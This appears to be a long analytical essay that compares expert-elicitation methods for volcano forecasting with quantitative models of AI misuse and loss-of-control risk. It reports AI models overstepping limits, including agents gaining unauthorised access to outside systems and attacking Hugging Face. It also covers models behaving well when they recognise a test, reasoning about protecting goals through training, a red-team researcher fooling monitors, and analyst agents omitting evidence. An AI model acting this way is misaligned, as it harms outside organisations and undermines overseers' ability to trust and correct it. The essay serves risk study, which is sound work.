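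This is strong evidence that some experts are better than others at answering seed questions. It does not show that a short test can identify them precisely, or that Cooke's formula is the best way to use the scores. Calleo's results without a cut-off suggest that much of the benefit may come from giving better scorers modestly more weight.

Cooke and his colleagues also compared ways of producing a best guess, using the average of the experts' medians as the baseline. Pooling the experts' full distributions with equal weights and taking the median improved on that baseline by 46 per cent. Performance weights raised the improvement to 65 per cent. Most of the gain came from asking experts for their uncertainty and pooling the full distributions, which an analyst can do without ranking the experts.

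### From seed questions to the real ones

All these studies test whether performance on some seed questions predicts performance on other seed questions from the same study, not on the target questions. Seed and target questions differed especially widely at Montserrat. The analysts there also brought the experts' weights closer together, so the weighting could have helped or harmed the forecasts less than in a typical study.

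Aspinall also describes a problem he calls "perverse informativeness". Experts may give narrower ranges for their predictions about the volcano than for the seed questions used to test them. An expert who is careful on the test but overconfident about the volcano would then receive more weight than their predictions deserve.

A tested panel can go badly wrong when everyone accepts the same premise, as one of Aspinall's medical examples shows. The experts estimated the risk to blood supplies from XMRV, a virus that some researchers had linked to chronic fatigue syndrome. They answered seventeen seed questions, two of which the organisers later dropped as ambiguous. The weighted estimate was that 1 in 279 American adults carried the virus, with a range from 1 in 12 to 1 in 305,500. The group called its prevalence estimates "reasonable" but saw a clear need for more evidence.

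Further research showed that XMRV was a laboratory contaminant and that the apparent infections were not real. The range spanned more than four orders of magnitude but still excluded the right answer, which was effectively zero. The experts may have been well calibrated on quantities that existed, but weighting their answers could not correct the flaw in the target question, which asked how common the infection was when it was uncertain whether anyone had it.

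In most cases, the true answer never becomes known. For example, six experts estimated how many deaths the smoke from Kuwait's 1991 oil fires had caused, and their best guesses were 13, 32, 54, 110, 164 and 2,874. Weighting the experts equally gave an estimate of 82 deaths, with a 90 per cent range of 18 to 400. Weighting them by performance gave 35, with a range of 16 to 54. The second range is a tenth as wide and excludes the best guesses of four of the six experts. The narrower range may reflect better judgement or false precision, and there is no count of the deaths to show which. The United Nations commission handling the claim rejected the estimate because it was not "actual data".

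### Forecasts at other volcanoes

Later work at other volcanoes shows that the approach can be transferred, but it has produced few tests of accuracy. During unrest at Santorini, in Greece, Aspinall built a Bayesian network that combined signs such as swelling ground, earthquakes and gas. On 20 March 2012 it gave these probabilities:

| Outcome at Santorini | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% |
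| Magma rises but does not erupt | 32.4% |
| Eruption beginning with a lava flow or dome | 29.8% |
| Eruption beginning with an explosion | 0.37% |

The network had given about a 70 per cent probability that the unrest would die down without an eruption, and it did. That was a respectable forecast, but someone who assumed that most unrest ends quietly would have done as well or better. The network's practical advantage was that officials could see how each new observation changed the odds while they still had time to act.

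The model of the 1976 crisis on Guadeloupe is a weaker test of forecasting, because the experts who supplied its probabilities knew that no magma had reached the surface. It is more useful for judging the dispute between the scientists. Even knowing the outcome, the experts gave judgements that implied roughly even odds of an eruption at the end of August 1976, with a range too wide to justify confidence on either side. The evacuation was defensible on the evidence at the time.

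At Vesuvius, experts used computer simulations and their wider experience to estimate where pyroclastic flows would go in a fairly large explosive eruption. The median probability that a flow would enter was 95 per cent for one sector around the volcano (range 67 to 99.9) and 45 per cent for another (range 10 to 84). Planners around Naples can already use these figures to decide which districts to evacuate first, but the estimates are untested because Vesuvius has not erupted since 1944.

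## How AI misuse risks are estimated with models and expert panels

The AI work that most resembles the Montserrat procedure deals with misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, rather than with loss of control. In December 2025 a team led by SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published models of nine kinds of cyberattack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it. As at Montserrat, the team split a harmful event into steps, took some numbers from records and others from experts, and combined them by Monte Carlo simulation. The team gave every expert the same weight, which the Montserrat scientists did not do.

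### Nine attack scenarios

The team defined each scenario by its attacker, target and method. The attackers range from an amateur who sends phishing emails to a state agency that steals missile designs. The team favoured common attacks, dropped unrealistic and duplicate ones, and kept only those in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. This selection makes it less surprising that they later found the AI of autumn 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios.

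Every scenario uses the same formula:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Because the factors multiply, modest changes add up. If AI raises each of the four by 20%, expected damage doubles.

The probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of success at each step. The team took the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, and assumed that an attack fails if any necessary step fails. This follows a single path through an event tree, which leaves out partial successes and alternative routes but keeps the number of questions manageable.

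### A ransomware gang without AI

The team published one baseline in full. In it, a gang of about ten people with about $1 million breaks into a firm of 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in the firm's internet-facing software, steals its data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom. The baseline assumes that AI gives such gangs no significant help. The team compiled it from police, government and industry reports, and a cybersecurity specialist reviewed it.

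| Factor | 5% | Most likely | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs making this kind of attack | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Getting in | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Mapping the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spreading to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collecting data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
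| Keeping remote control | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Sending the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypting the files | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Getting the victim to pay | 15% | 30% | 50% |

Multiplying the most likely values gives 2,000 attempts a year. About 6.4% of them, or 128, get as far as encrypting the files, and about 38 victims pay. According to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), the worksheet for the experts listed an average payment of $550,000. At that average, ransoms would total about $21 million a year, excluding recovery costs.

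The mean is higher, for the same reason as in the imaginary village at Montserrat. For quantities such as the number of gangs, the team fitted a distribution whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a and b are the lowest and highest possible values and m is the most likely value. For the number of gangs, m is 10 and b is above 40, so the mean is more than 13.

Some of these inputs are little better than educated guesses. To reach their estimate of ten gangs, the team started from 700 groups and individuals who rent ransomware from larger criminal organisations. They assumed that roughly a third were gangs of the right size, that 40% of these gangs attacked firms of this size, that 40% of the remainder both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through software flaws. Their sources' figures for the share of attacks that involve data theft ranged from 30% to 96%.

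The number of attempts also conflicts with the rest of the table. The team estimated 150 a year from the gang's working capacity, 350 from past successes and 400 from the income a gang would need, and settled on 200. The estimates of 350 and 400 assume that 10% of attempts succeed technically. With the 6.4% that the table implies, they rise to about 550 and 630, both above the team's 95% quantile. One of the team's main arguments for using numbers is that publishing its calculations lets others find such problems.

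### From benchmark results to damage

To add AI to the model, the team needed to know how much a system with given abilities would change each factor. They measured ability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Murray and four colleagues had tried this on a smaller scale in March 2025, in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates through Expert Elicitation*. They used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises that its makers rank by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one.

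The experts in that study estimated the chance that an attacker would succeed in developing malware. Without AI, the chance was 25%. They then made an estimate for each of five exercises, assuming that the attacker had an AI system that could solve that exercise but nothing harder. Their answers form a curve relating benchmark performance to one factor in a risk model. The estimates could not be checked against a true answer, but Lorenz and Fritz report that two panels of experts differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. At least one panel must therefore have been wrong by more than 8 points on average.

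The December study extended the idea to whole attacks and added BountyBench, a set of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The team chose one of the two benchmarks for each factor. They joined the factors in a Bayesian network with the benchmark results at the top, so an analyst can enter the results and calculate the damage. Unlike the network built for Soufrière Hills, this one can't also be used to infer causes from effects.

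Assigning a real AI system to a level on BountyBench was awkward. The best system Murray and colleagues knew of had found five flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, the closest such total that does not exceed 113, so the team treated the system as able to find the 14 easiest flaws, although it had found only two of them. They acknowledge that the procedure is imperfect and that the published scores were already out of date.

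In each run of the simulation, the computer picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's distributions. This preserves links between an expert's answers. If one expert thinks AI doubles each of the four factors and another thinks it changes none, their estimates of total damage are 16 times and 1 times the baseline, which average 8.5 times. If the computer picked an expert separately for each factor, the average would be only about 5 times. Picking experts with equal probability also lets one extreme answer dominate the mean, as could happen with the Montserrat estimate for an unprecedented explosion.

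### What the human experts answered

The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They considered only the ransomware scenario above. Each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of AI ability, making 50 estimates in each of two rounds. For every estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. Between rounds, they discussed their reasons online, with experienced forecasters as facilitators.

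The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs and the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. The contrast is partly because probabilities can't exceed 100%. If encryption already succeeds 80% of the time, AI can raise that rate by at most a quarter, to 100%, but the number of gangs has no such limit.

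In the discussion, some experts thought AI would bring in new gangs. Others replied that the main barrier is being accepted by an established ransomware group, and that one such group had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. The experts also disagreed about whether a system that is good at programming would be any better at getting victims to pay.

Across the nine scenarios, all four factors in the main formula contributed to a similar degree to the uncertainty in total damage, so better data on any one of them would still leave a wide range of estimates.

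The team had no true answers to test the experts against, so they checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, and averaged 0.38. This check can't replace a calibration score, because an expert who confidently disagreed with the group and was right would do badly on it. A few answers looked like mistakes. One expert's value with AI was a third of the baseline, and another expert gave the same answer at every level of ability.

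### What the language models answered

The nine scenarios required thousands of estimates, more than nine experts could produce, so the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the main results. The model answered as five characters, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. One cybersecurity expert checked the answers for implausible values.

On the ransomware scenario, which both panels considered, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. The formula multiplied these differences together, so the human panel's estimate of the increase in total damage was in some cases more than ten times the model's. The five characters also disagreed less than the human experts did, and sometimes predicted less damage from a more capable AI.

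Part of the gap may come from a mistake in assigning levels. The team represented current AI in the human panel's estimates with a flaw that the paper ranks 13th in one place and 16th in another. If 16th is right, the team's rule would have selected a much easier flaw, and the human estimate for current AI is too high. This mistake cannot explain the whole gap, because the human estimates were also much higher for an AI that could solve every task.

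In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, the calculation implied that current AI reduced the damage. The rationale generated by the language model was that unreliable tools would hinder skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues found that the model's estimates often replaced a wide, lopsided baseline range with a narrow, symmetric one, which alone can lower the mean. For example, the baseline for the number of gangs had a best guess of 10 and a mean of 13 or more. A model estimate of 11, with a range from 8 to 14, would raise the best guess but lower the mean to 11. The team advises against using any of the exact figures for decisions.

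### Testing language models against known answers

Lorenz and Fritz tested language-model panels on questions with known answers. For each of three cybersecurity benchmarks, they hid one AI system's score, showed a panel the other systems' scores and asked it to estimate the missing one. Panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other systems' scores was off by 12 to 20 points. When Lorenz and Fritz withheld the names of the systems and benchmarks, the panels lost nearly all their accuracy on two of the three benchmarks, so they had been relying on knowledge of those systems and not just on patterns in the numbers.

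The ranges were less convincing than the best guesses. They contained the true score in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as confidence intervals. A risk calculation needs good ranges, especially for rare and severe outcomes. The test also covers a subject that language models may know unusually well, so a panel that can predict an AI system's score on a hacking test may still be poor at estimating how many criminals will use the system.

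Lorenz and Fritz also gave their panels the questions from earlier human studies. On the malware question of March 2025, GPT-5.1's answers differed from one human panel's by 5 points on average, less than the two human panels differed from each other. On the ransomware scenario, the models again matched people better on probabilities than on numbers of gangs and attempts. This agreement is only indirect evidence, because the human answers are also untested.

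One disagreement came from the wording of a question. The worksheet gave a 30% chance of payment and an average payment of $550,000. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two and started from $165,000, although the question was about the size of a payment that had been made. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded it, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. A facilitator at Montserrat could have caught such a misunderstanding during discussion. With a language model, the researchers could find it in the written reasoning and easily repeat the whole exercise.

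### The missing performance weights

No published study of AI risk appears to have scored its experts on seed questions and weighted them as Cooke does. Some choose experts by their credentials instead. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 people, required at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. Such experience shows familiarity with the subject, but the peer rankings of Aspinall's reservoir engineers were a poor guide to how well they judged uncertainty.

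Lorenz and Fritz came close to using the classical model when they repeated a 2019 study of sea-level rise from melting ice sheets. That study, which Aspinall and Cooke co-wrote, used performance weights, but Lorenz and Fritz pooled the answers with equal weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to language models, but on exam questions rather than risks. The weighted group's accuracy rose from 85.9% with five seed questions per subject to 87.4% with fifty.

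Murray and colleagues, who model cyber risk, describe several obstacles, though they do not present them as arguments against performance weights. They have no objective data linking a benchmark score to a change in a risk factor, few people know both AI and cybersecurity well, and the elicitation already takes weeks or months. The team uses a structured discussion and several experts to limit individual biases.

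These obstacles are not decisive, because only the seed questions need known answers. Security companies publish figures on ransom payments and active gangs every quarter or year, so experts could predict the next figures. Hanea and Nane rank this kind of seed question highest. Ten such questions would be a small addition to two rounds of 50 estimates. The published figures often conflict, so each question would have to specify which report will supply the answer.

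The panel's size is a stronger reason for caution, because Cooke's optimised weights could give one or two of the nine experts almost all the influence. The analysts could avoid this by using performance weights without a cut-off, and could publish the equal-weight result alongside the performance-weighted one.

### Biological misuse

Quantitative work on biological misuse is less developed. Murray and colleagues describe estimates by Luca Righetti and John Halstead that start from a hypothetical experiment in which AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. Righetti and Halstead estimated how much this would raise the probability of an epidemic started by a lone terrorist. The reasoning resembles the cyber model's, but it starts from an experimental result instead of a benchmark score.

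Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk so far. But there are few cases from which to estimate the individual steps of an attack, and the past record can't show how the risk will change as AI improves. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) say that there is also no equivalent of MITRE ATT&CK for biological attacks. Teams that divide such an attack into different steps will find it hard to compare their results.

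### Benchmarks and real attacks

Participants in that workshop broadly agreed that general benchmarks are a weak basis for risk estimates. A benchmark can show that an AI system has an ability, but not how often criminals will use it or how much harm will follow. Developers may also tune systems to do well on a test, and some systems can detect when they are being tested.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they had no suitable benchmark for deceiving people, so they used hacking tests even for steps that depend on persuasion. They think the ideal evidence would come from experiments comparing attackers with and without AI, but they note that such experiments are expensive, cannot realistically be run on state spies, and can test only existing systems. Benchmarks let experts consider more capable systems in advance. That is a good reason to prompt experts with benchmarks, but it does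 not show that the experts' answers are right.

Jackson and colleagues suggest checking individual parts of a model instead of waiting for a catastrophe to test the whole model. Researchers already measure how much AI helps novice hackers complete a task. They could compare these results with the experts' estimates before adding the new data to the model.

### Dependence between factors and between experts

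Most AI risk models treat their factors as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that writes good malware will probably also be good at hiding it. Modelling every link is difficult because the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 with five factors to 45 with ten. The cyber team replies that their model captures some of the dependence, since the same benchmark results feed several factors and each run uses a single expert's answers.

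Dependence between experts is a particular problem for language-model panels. Lorenz and Fritz found that the answers of different characters run on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question in the first round, while those of the same character run on different models differed by 4.8. After the panels had seen a summary of the answers, the gap between characters shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models hardly changed. Five characters on one model are therefore a poor substitute for five independent experts, and their agreement is weak evidence. Lorenz and Fritz recommend comparing different models and looking at first-round answers to judge uncertainty.

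Jackson and colleagues are also concerned that language models would be estimating the danger of systems like themselves, and that more capable models might give biased or even strategic answers. They do not rule out using language models, because human experts are scarce, but they want human oversight and checks against independent data.

### How quickly the estimates age

Cybercrime changes quickly even without AI. The average payment to users of LockBit, a once-dominant ransomware service, fell from about $30,000 in 2024 to about $5,000 in 2025. The cyber team's measure of current AI dates from October 2025. The baseline for the calculation is what attackers could have done without AI, and this will also become harder to observe as they adopt AI in ways that outsiders cannot see.

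Murray and colleagues accept that the models need constant revision. Their link from benchmark scores to damage makes part of this easier, because an analyst can enter a new AI system's scores without questioning the experts again. But once a system solves every benchmark task, a more capable successor would get the same estimate.

The team also left out improvements in defence, on the grounds that attackers usually adopt AI faster, and assumed that attackers could get round any safeguards. Both choices tend to raise the estimates. But the nine scenarios cover only part of cybercrime, so their combined damage could still underestimate the total.

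Workshop participants generally favoured updating a model after important changes in the evidence, such as the release of a much more capable system, and not only on fixed dates. Each Montserrat assessment was likewise valid only until the next significant event. Lorenz and Fritz propose rerunning language-model panels whenever important evidence changes. In their ice-sheet study, adding observations made after 2018 lowered GPT-5.1's median estimates by 11 to 28%. This shows that a panel can respond quickly to new evidence, but nobody will know for decades whether the new estimates are better.

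## What loss-of-control estimation has and lacks for the same procedure

In a loss of control, AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people can no longer correct. Analysts estimating this risk also have to estimate what the AI system itself will try to do, whereas in a cyberattack a human criminal supplies the motive. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control too, but they have tested it mostly on cyberattacks.

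The scientists at Montserrat had partial models they could check, records of other eruptions, instruments on the volcano, and forecasts whose outcomes were known within a year. The volcano did not react to being studied, and the panel's client could move people out of danger. AI researchers have versions of most of these advantages for minor incidents, but very few for a catastrophe.

### Chains of conditional probabilities

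The best-known early model is a single path through an event tree. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the risk of a catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened. The last column describes the current evidence for each step.

| Step | Carlsmith's probability | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
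| People can build AI that plans and acts well enough to gain real power | 65% | Tests of what AI agents can do |
| Companies have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | Companies' behaviour so far |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | Some experiments on current models, otherwise opinion |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Opinion |
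| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | Opinion |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | A judgement about values |

The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Reviewers of his argument gave totals from 0.00002% to more than 77%, so the highest was nearly four million times the lowest. Splitting the question showed where the reviewers disagreed but did not lead them to agree.

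A much more detailed breakdown appears in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers two of the company's Claude models, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system it calls Model 2. Anthropic asked whether a model might use its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions and so make a later catastrophe more likely. It listed eight ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of future models or copying itself to outside computers.

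Anthropic then distinguished three kinds of misalignment (a tendency to act against the developer's intentions). For each kind, the expected harm depends on whether the misalignment exists, how much harm it would do if unchecked, and whether safeguards would fail.

| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Harm if unchecked | Do safeguards fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | Yes, observed | Low | Unlikely |
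| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely | Not rated separately | Somewhat unlikely |
| Unknown, severe and limited to certain situations | Rated together with harm, as low | Rated together with existence, as low | Unlikely |

Measurements inform some of these entries. Anthropic has seen the known misalignment in its own records, and outsiders have tested its safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had a researcher spend weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model (METR 2026). The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

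Other entries depend mainly on opinion. For example, nobody can measure the harm from an undiscovered kind of misalignment. Anthropic also has to assume that its eight routes cover the important dangers, just as the Montserrat simulations could include only the events on the tree.

Many of the entries depend on the same claim, that the models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do, so the entries are less separate than they look. If the claim is true, the lack of evidence of severe misalignment is reassuring, but if it is false, several safeguards could fail together. Suppose a disaster requires three safeguards to fail, each with a 1 in 10 chance. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 1,000. If there is also a 5% chance that the model can hide well enough to defeat all three, the total rises to about 5%, and almost all of that risk comes from the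 chance that the shared claim is false.

Murray and colleagues describe two other recent approaches. Chin (2025) maps the steps from a hazard to a catastrophe, including loss of control, but does not quantify them. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) multiply the probabilities that a dangerous ability exists, that someone misuses it and that harm follows. They use broad bands because they think precise probabilities can't be obtained. Their formula suits misuse better than loss of control, where the missing number is the probability that the system misuses the ability on its own.

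AI researchers can test parts of the chain repeatedly, as the volcanologists did with ash fall, and this is the best argument that they have usable mechanisms. They can measure how often a monitor catches a forbidden action or how long a task an agent can complete. But no validated model predicts a system's goals from its training. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that developers have no complete blueprint of a system's internal logic, and that its behaviour in the laboratory is unlikely to establish how it will behave elsewhere. Montserrat's models similarly worked above ground but performed poorly below it, though with AI the part nobody can model contributes more to the risk than it did there.

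### Which past events are comparable

Until recently, there were almost no real events to count. There are now several, though the rate depends heavily on where researchers look. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking hacking tests and had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately allowed internet access. In some runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

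| Where researchers looked | Cases found | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests of Mythos 5 | 9 in 43 runs | About 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's first search, of hacking tests | 3 in about 141,000 transcripts | About 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's wider search, of many kinds of session | 4 in about 481 million transcripts | About 1 in 120 million |

The highest rate is about 25 million times the lowest. The scientists at Montserrat had a similar problem when estimating the rate of huge explosions, which changed by a factor of 30 depending on whether they counted all volcanoes or only active ones. None of the rates in the table applies directly to an ordinary company. The hacking tests encouraged aggressive behaviour and ran without the usual safeguards, while in most of the 481 million transcripts the model probably had no chance to reach an outside system. One partner built all four tests in which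 Anthropic found incidents, so those tests are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

The incidents can be large. *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarises an investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

At Montserrat, large and small flows came from the same dome, so scientists could fit one distribution to their volumes. Counting small AI incidents will similarly help to estimate the probability of a loss of control if it would be a larger version of an agent breaking rules to finish a task. But a system that deliberately waited until it could succeed in taking control might cause no small incidents first. The record so far can't show which of these routes to a loss of control is more likely, and it comes from older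 systems that may be too weak to do much harm.

### Signals from a subject that may react

AI researchers have a big advantage over volcanologists in monitoring because they can repeat their tests. AISI could give the same model a test 43 times, while volcanologists could not run the same week of an eruption twice. AI researchers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before acting, and search millions of old transcripts when they learn what to look for.

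But to infer a hidden state from a signal, they need to know how likely the signal is in each state. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned. A safe model passes a safety test 99% of the time, and a misaligned one passes 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the probability of misalignment to about 3%. If a misaligned model can recognise the test and behave well, it might pass 95% of the time. A pass then lowers the probability only to 9.6%, so it is almost no evidence of safety.

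Researchers can estimate the pass rate of misaligned models by deliberately training some, as Anthropic has done. But a model trained to be misaligned may be easier to catch than one that became misaligned by accident, so the estimate may be too optimistic.

An AI model might behave better because it is being monitored, whereas a tiltmeter has no effect on a volcano. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, report that this Chinese language model occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape later models. They had not tried to prompt this reasoning, and the tasks did not mention training. In some cases the model considered that a bad action might be reinforced and become more common, and it took this into account when deciding what to do.

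In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. The worry is that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and keep those goals for later. The finding shows that a current model can produce one of the kinds of reasoning such deception would require, but not that GLM-5.3 was deceptive in this way.

Højmark and Newman suspect that the habit grew out of reasoning about what earns a reward in training. OpenAI found so much such reasoning in one of its own experiments that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was being tested. A model might guess wrongly about which behaviour a test rewards, so bad behaviour in a test is not always good evidence of bad goals either.

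However, a model's reaction to assessment can itself be a signal. The Apollo researchers noticed the behaviour because GLM-5.3 wrote its reasoning down. Researchers can use this signal as long as the written reasoning reflects what drives the model's actions and developers don't train the model to hide it.

### How far the experts disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest test of whether experts can agree on such risks, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over several months, 169 people, including subject experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on short-term questions), made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The table gives the median forecasts for AI, where a catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

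| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The debate hardly narrowed the gap. In a 2023 follow-up, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. After eight weeks of discussion, the median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% among the worried and 0.12% among the sceptics. The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might change their minds, but the answer to even the best one would have closed only about 5% of the gap.

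With views this far apart, the pooled probability depends mostly on the weights. Equal weights for one typical member of each group give about 10%. At Montserrat, the weights still differed by 27 to 1 after the analysts had reduced the calibration power. The same ratio here would give either 0.8% or 19%, depending on which of the two members did better on the test.

That would be acceptable if the test could identify the better judges of catastrophe. In 2025 the institute scored the tournament's short-term forecasts and found no clear relationship between accuracy and views about long-term risk. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025,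 and experts had given 8.6%.

This result is a serious problem for performance weighting of long-term forecasts, but it does not rule the method out. The forecasts covered only a few years, and many of the questions had little to do with how an AI system might escape control. Better seed questions might distinguish the forecasters more usefully. For now, nobody can tell from a track record whether the worried group or the sceptical one deserves more weight.

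### Who holds the data and who can act

The committee at Montserrat depended on the observatory for data, but neither of them had created the hazard. An AI company can create the hazard, hold the data about it and be the client who decides what to do.

This affected METR's review of Anthropic's August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, based their conclusions solely on the company's internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

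METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low as of July 2026. But the reviewers gave most of the credit to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or training, so the conclusion may not hold for a more capable model. They found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

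Access has since improved. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), six METR staff began in October to receive nearly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk team, and the company cannot veto their risk analysis. But Anthropic can still remove confidential details. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but outsiders could not check its reasoning.

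The reviewers do not always agree with the company. Anthropic had concluded that its models had not crossed an early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and social ties that would disqualify a financial auditor. METR discloses that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those companies' employees. A panel that included people from outside this circle would be easier to trust, though these ties do not show that METR's conclusions are wrong. Montserrat's record has a similar weakness because much of it comes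 from the people who did the work.

Independent investigators also need complete data. In the Hugging Face case, they made major findings only after OpenAI gave them fuller records, according to *Agent Risks and Oversight*. The AI agents that helped with the analysis had repeatedly left out evidence and been too confident.

There is some evidence that the companies will act. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed part of their training to improve safety after the recent incidents. A company can stop a training run faster than a governor can evacuate a valley. It also bears much of the loss from stopping, while most of the people at risk are outside the company and have no say. METR's work has begun to cover more than one firm. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI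 all took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally.

### A small elicitation for one company

The procedure fits a narrow, common event much better than a catastrophe. The example below is the author's illustration, and all its probabilities are invented. A company uses AI agents for its own software work and wants to estimate the probability that, within the next twelve months and given current conditions, an agent will change, copy or delete something on a live system that its instructions forbade it to touch.

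Four seed questions might be:

1. How many of the company's next 10,000 agent sessions will its monitoring software flag?
2. What percentage of the flagged sessions that staff review next month will they confirm as breaking a rule?
3. Testers will plant 200 forbidden actions in ordinary sessions next month. How many will the software catch?
4. In 2026 Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. How many did it pass on for a closer look?

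The answer to the last question is 9.2 million, which is outside the range of an expert who gave 1, 3 and 8 million as the three quantiles. It is the weakest of the four questions because its answer is public. The others resolve within weeks and are closer to the target than Montserrat's questions about death tolls and evacuation costs. But only the company would know the answers, so it would have to share them with whoever scored the experts.

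A real test would need at least ten questions. With only four, an expert would still get a calibration score of 0.25 if two answers fell outside their 90% ranges, one above and one below.

The event tree runs from the target event towards a catastrophe. The second column gives the median probability of each step if the earlier ones have happened. The fourth shows how uncertain the probability of the whole path so far is, by giving the top of its 90% range divided by the bottom.

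| Step | Probability of this step | Probability of getting this far | Top of range divided by bottom | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent takes a forbidden action on a live system | 0.5 | 1 in 2 | 2 | Company logs |
| Monitoring does not stop it at once | 0.2 | 1 in 10 | 5 | Tests with planted actions |
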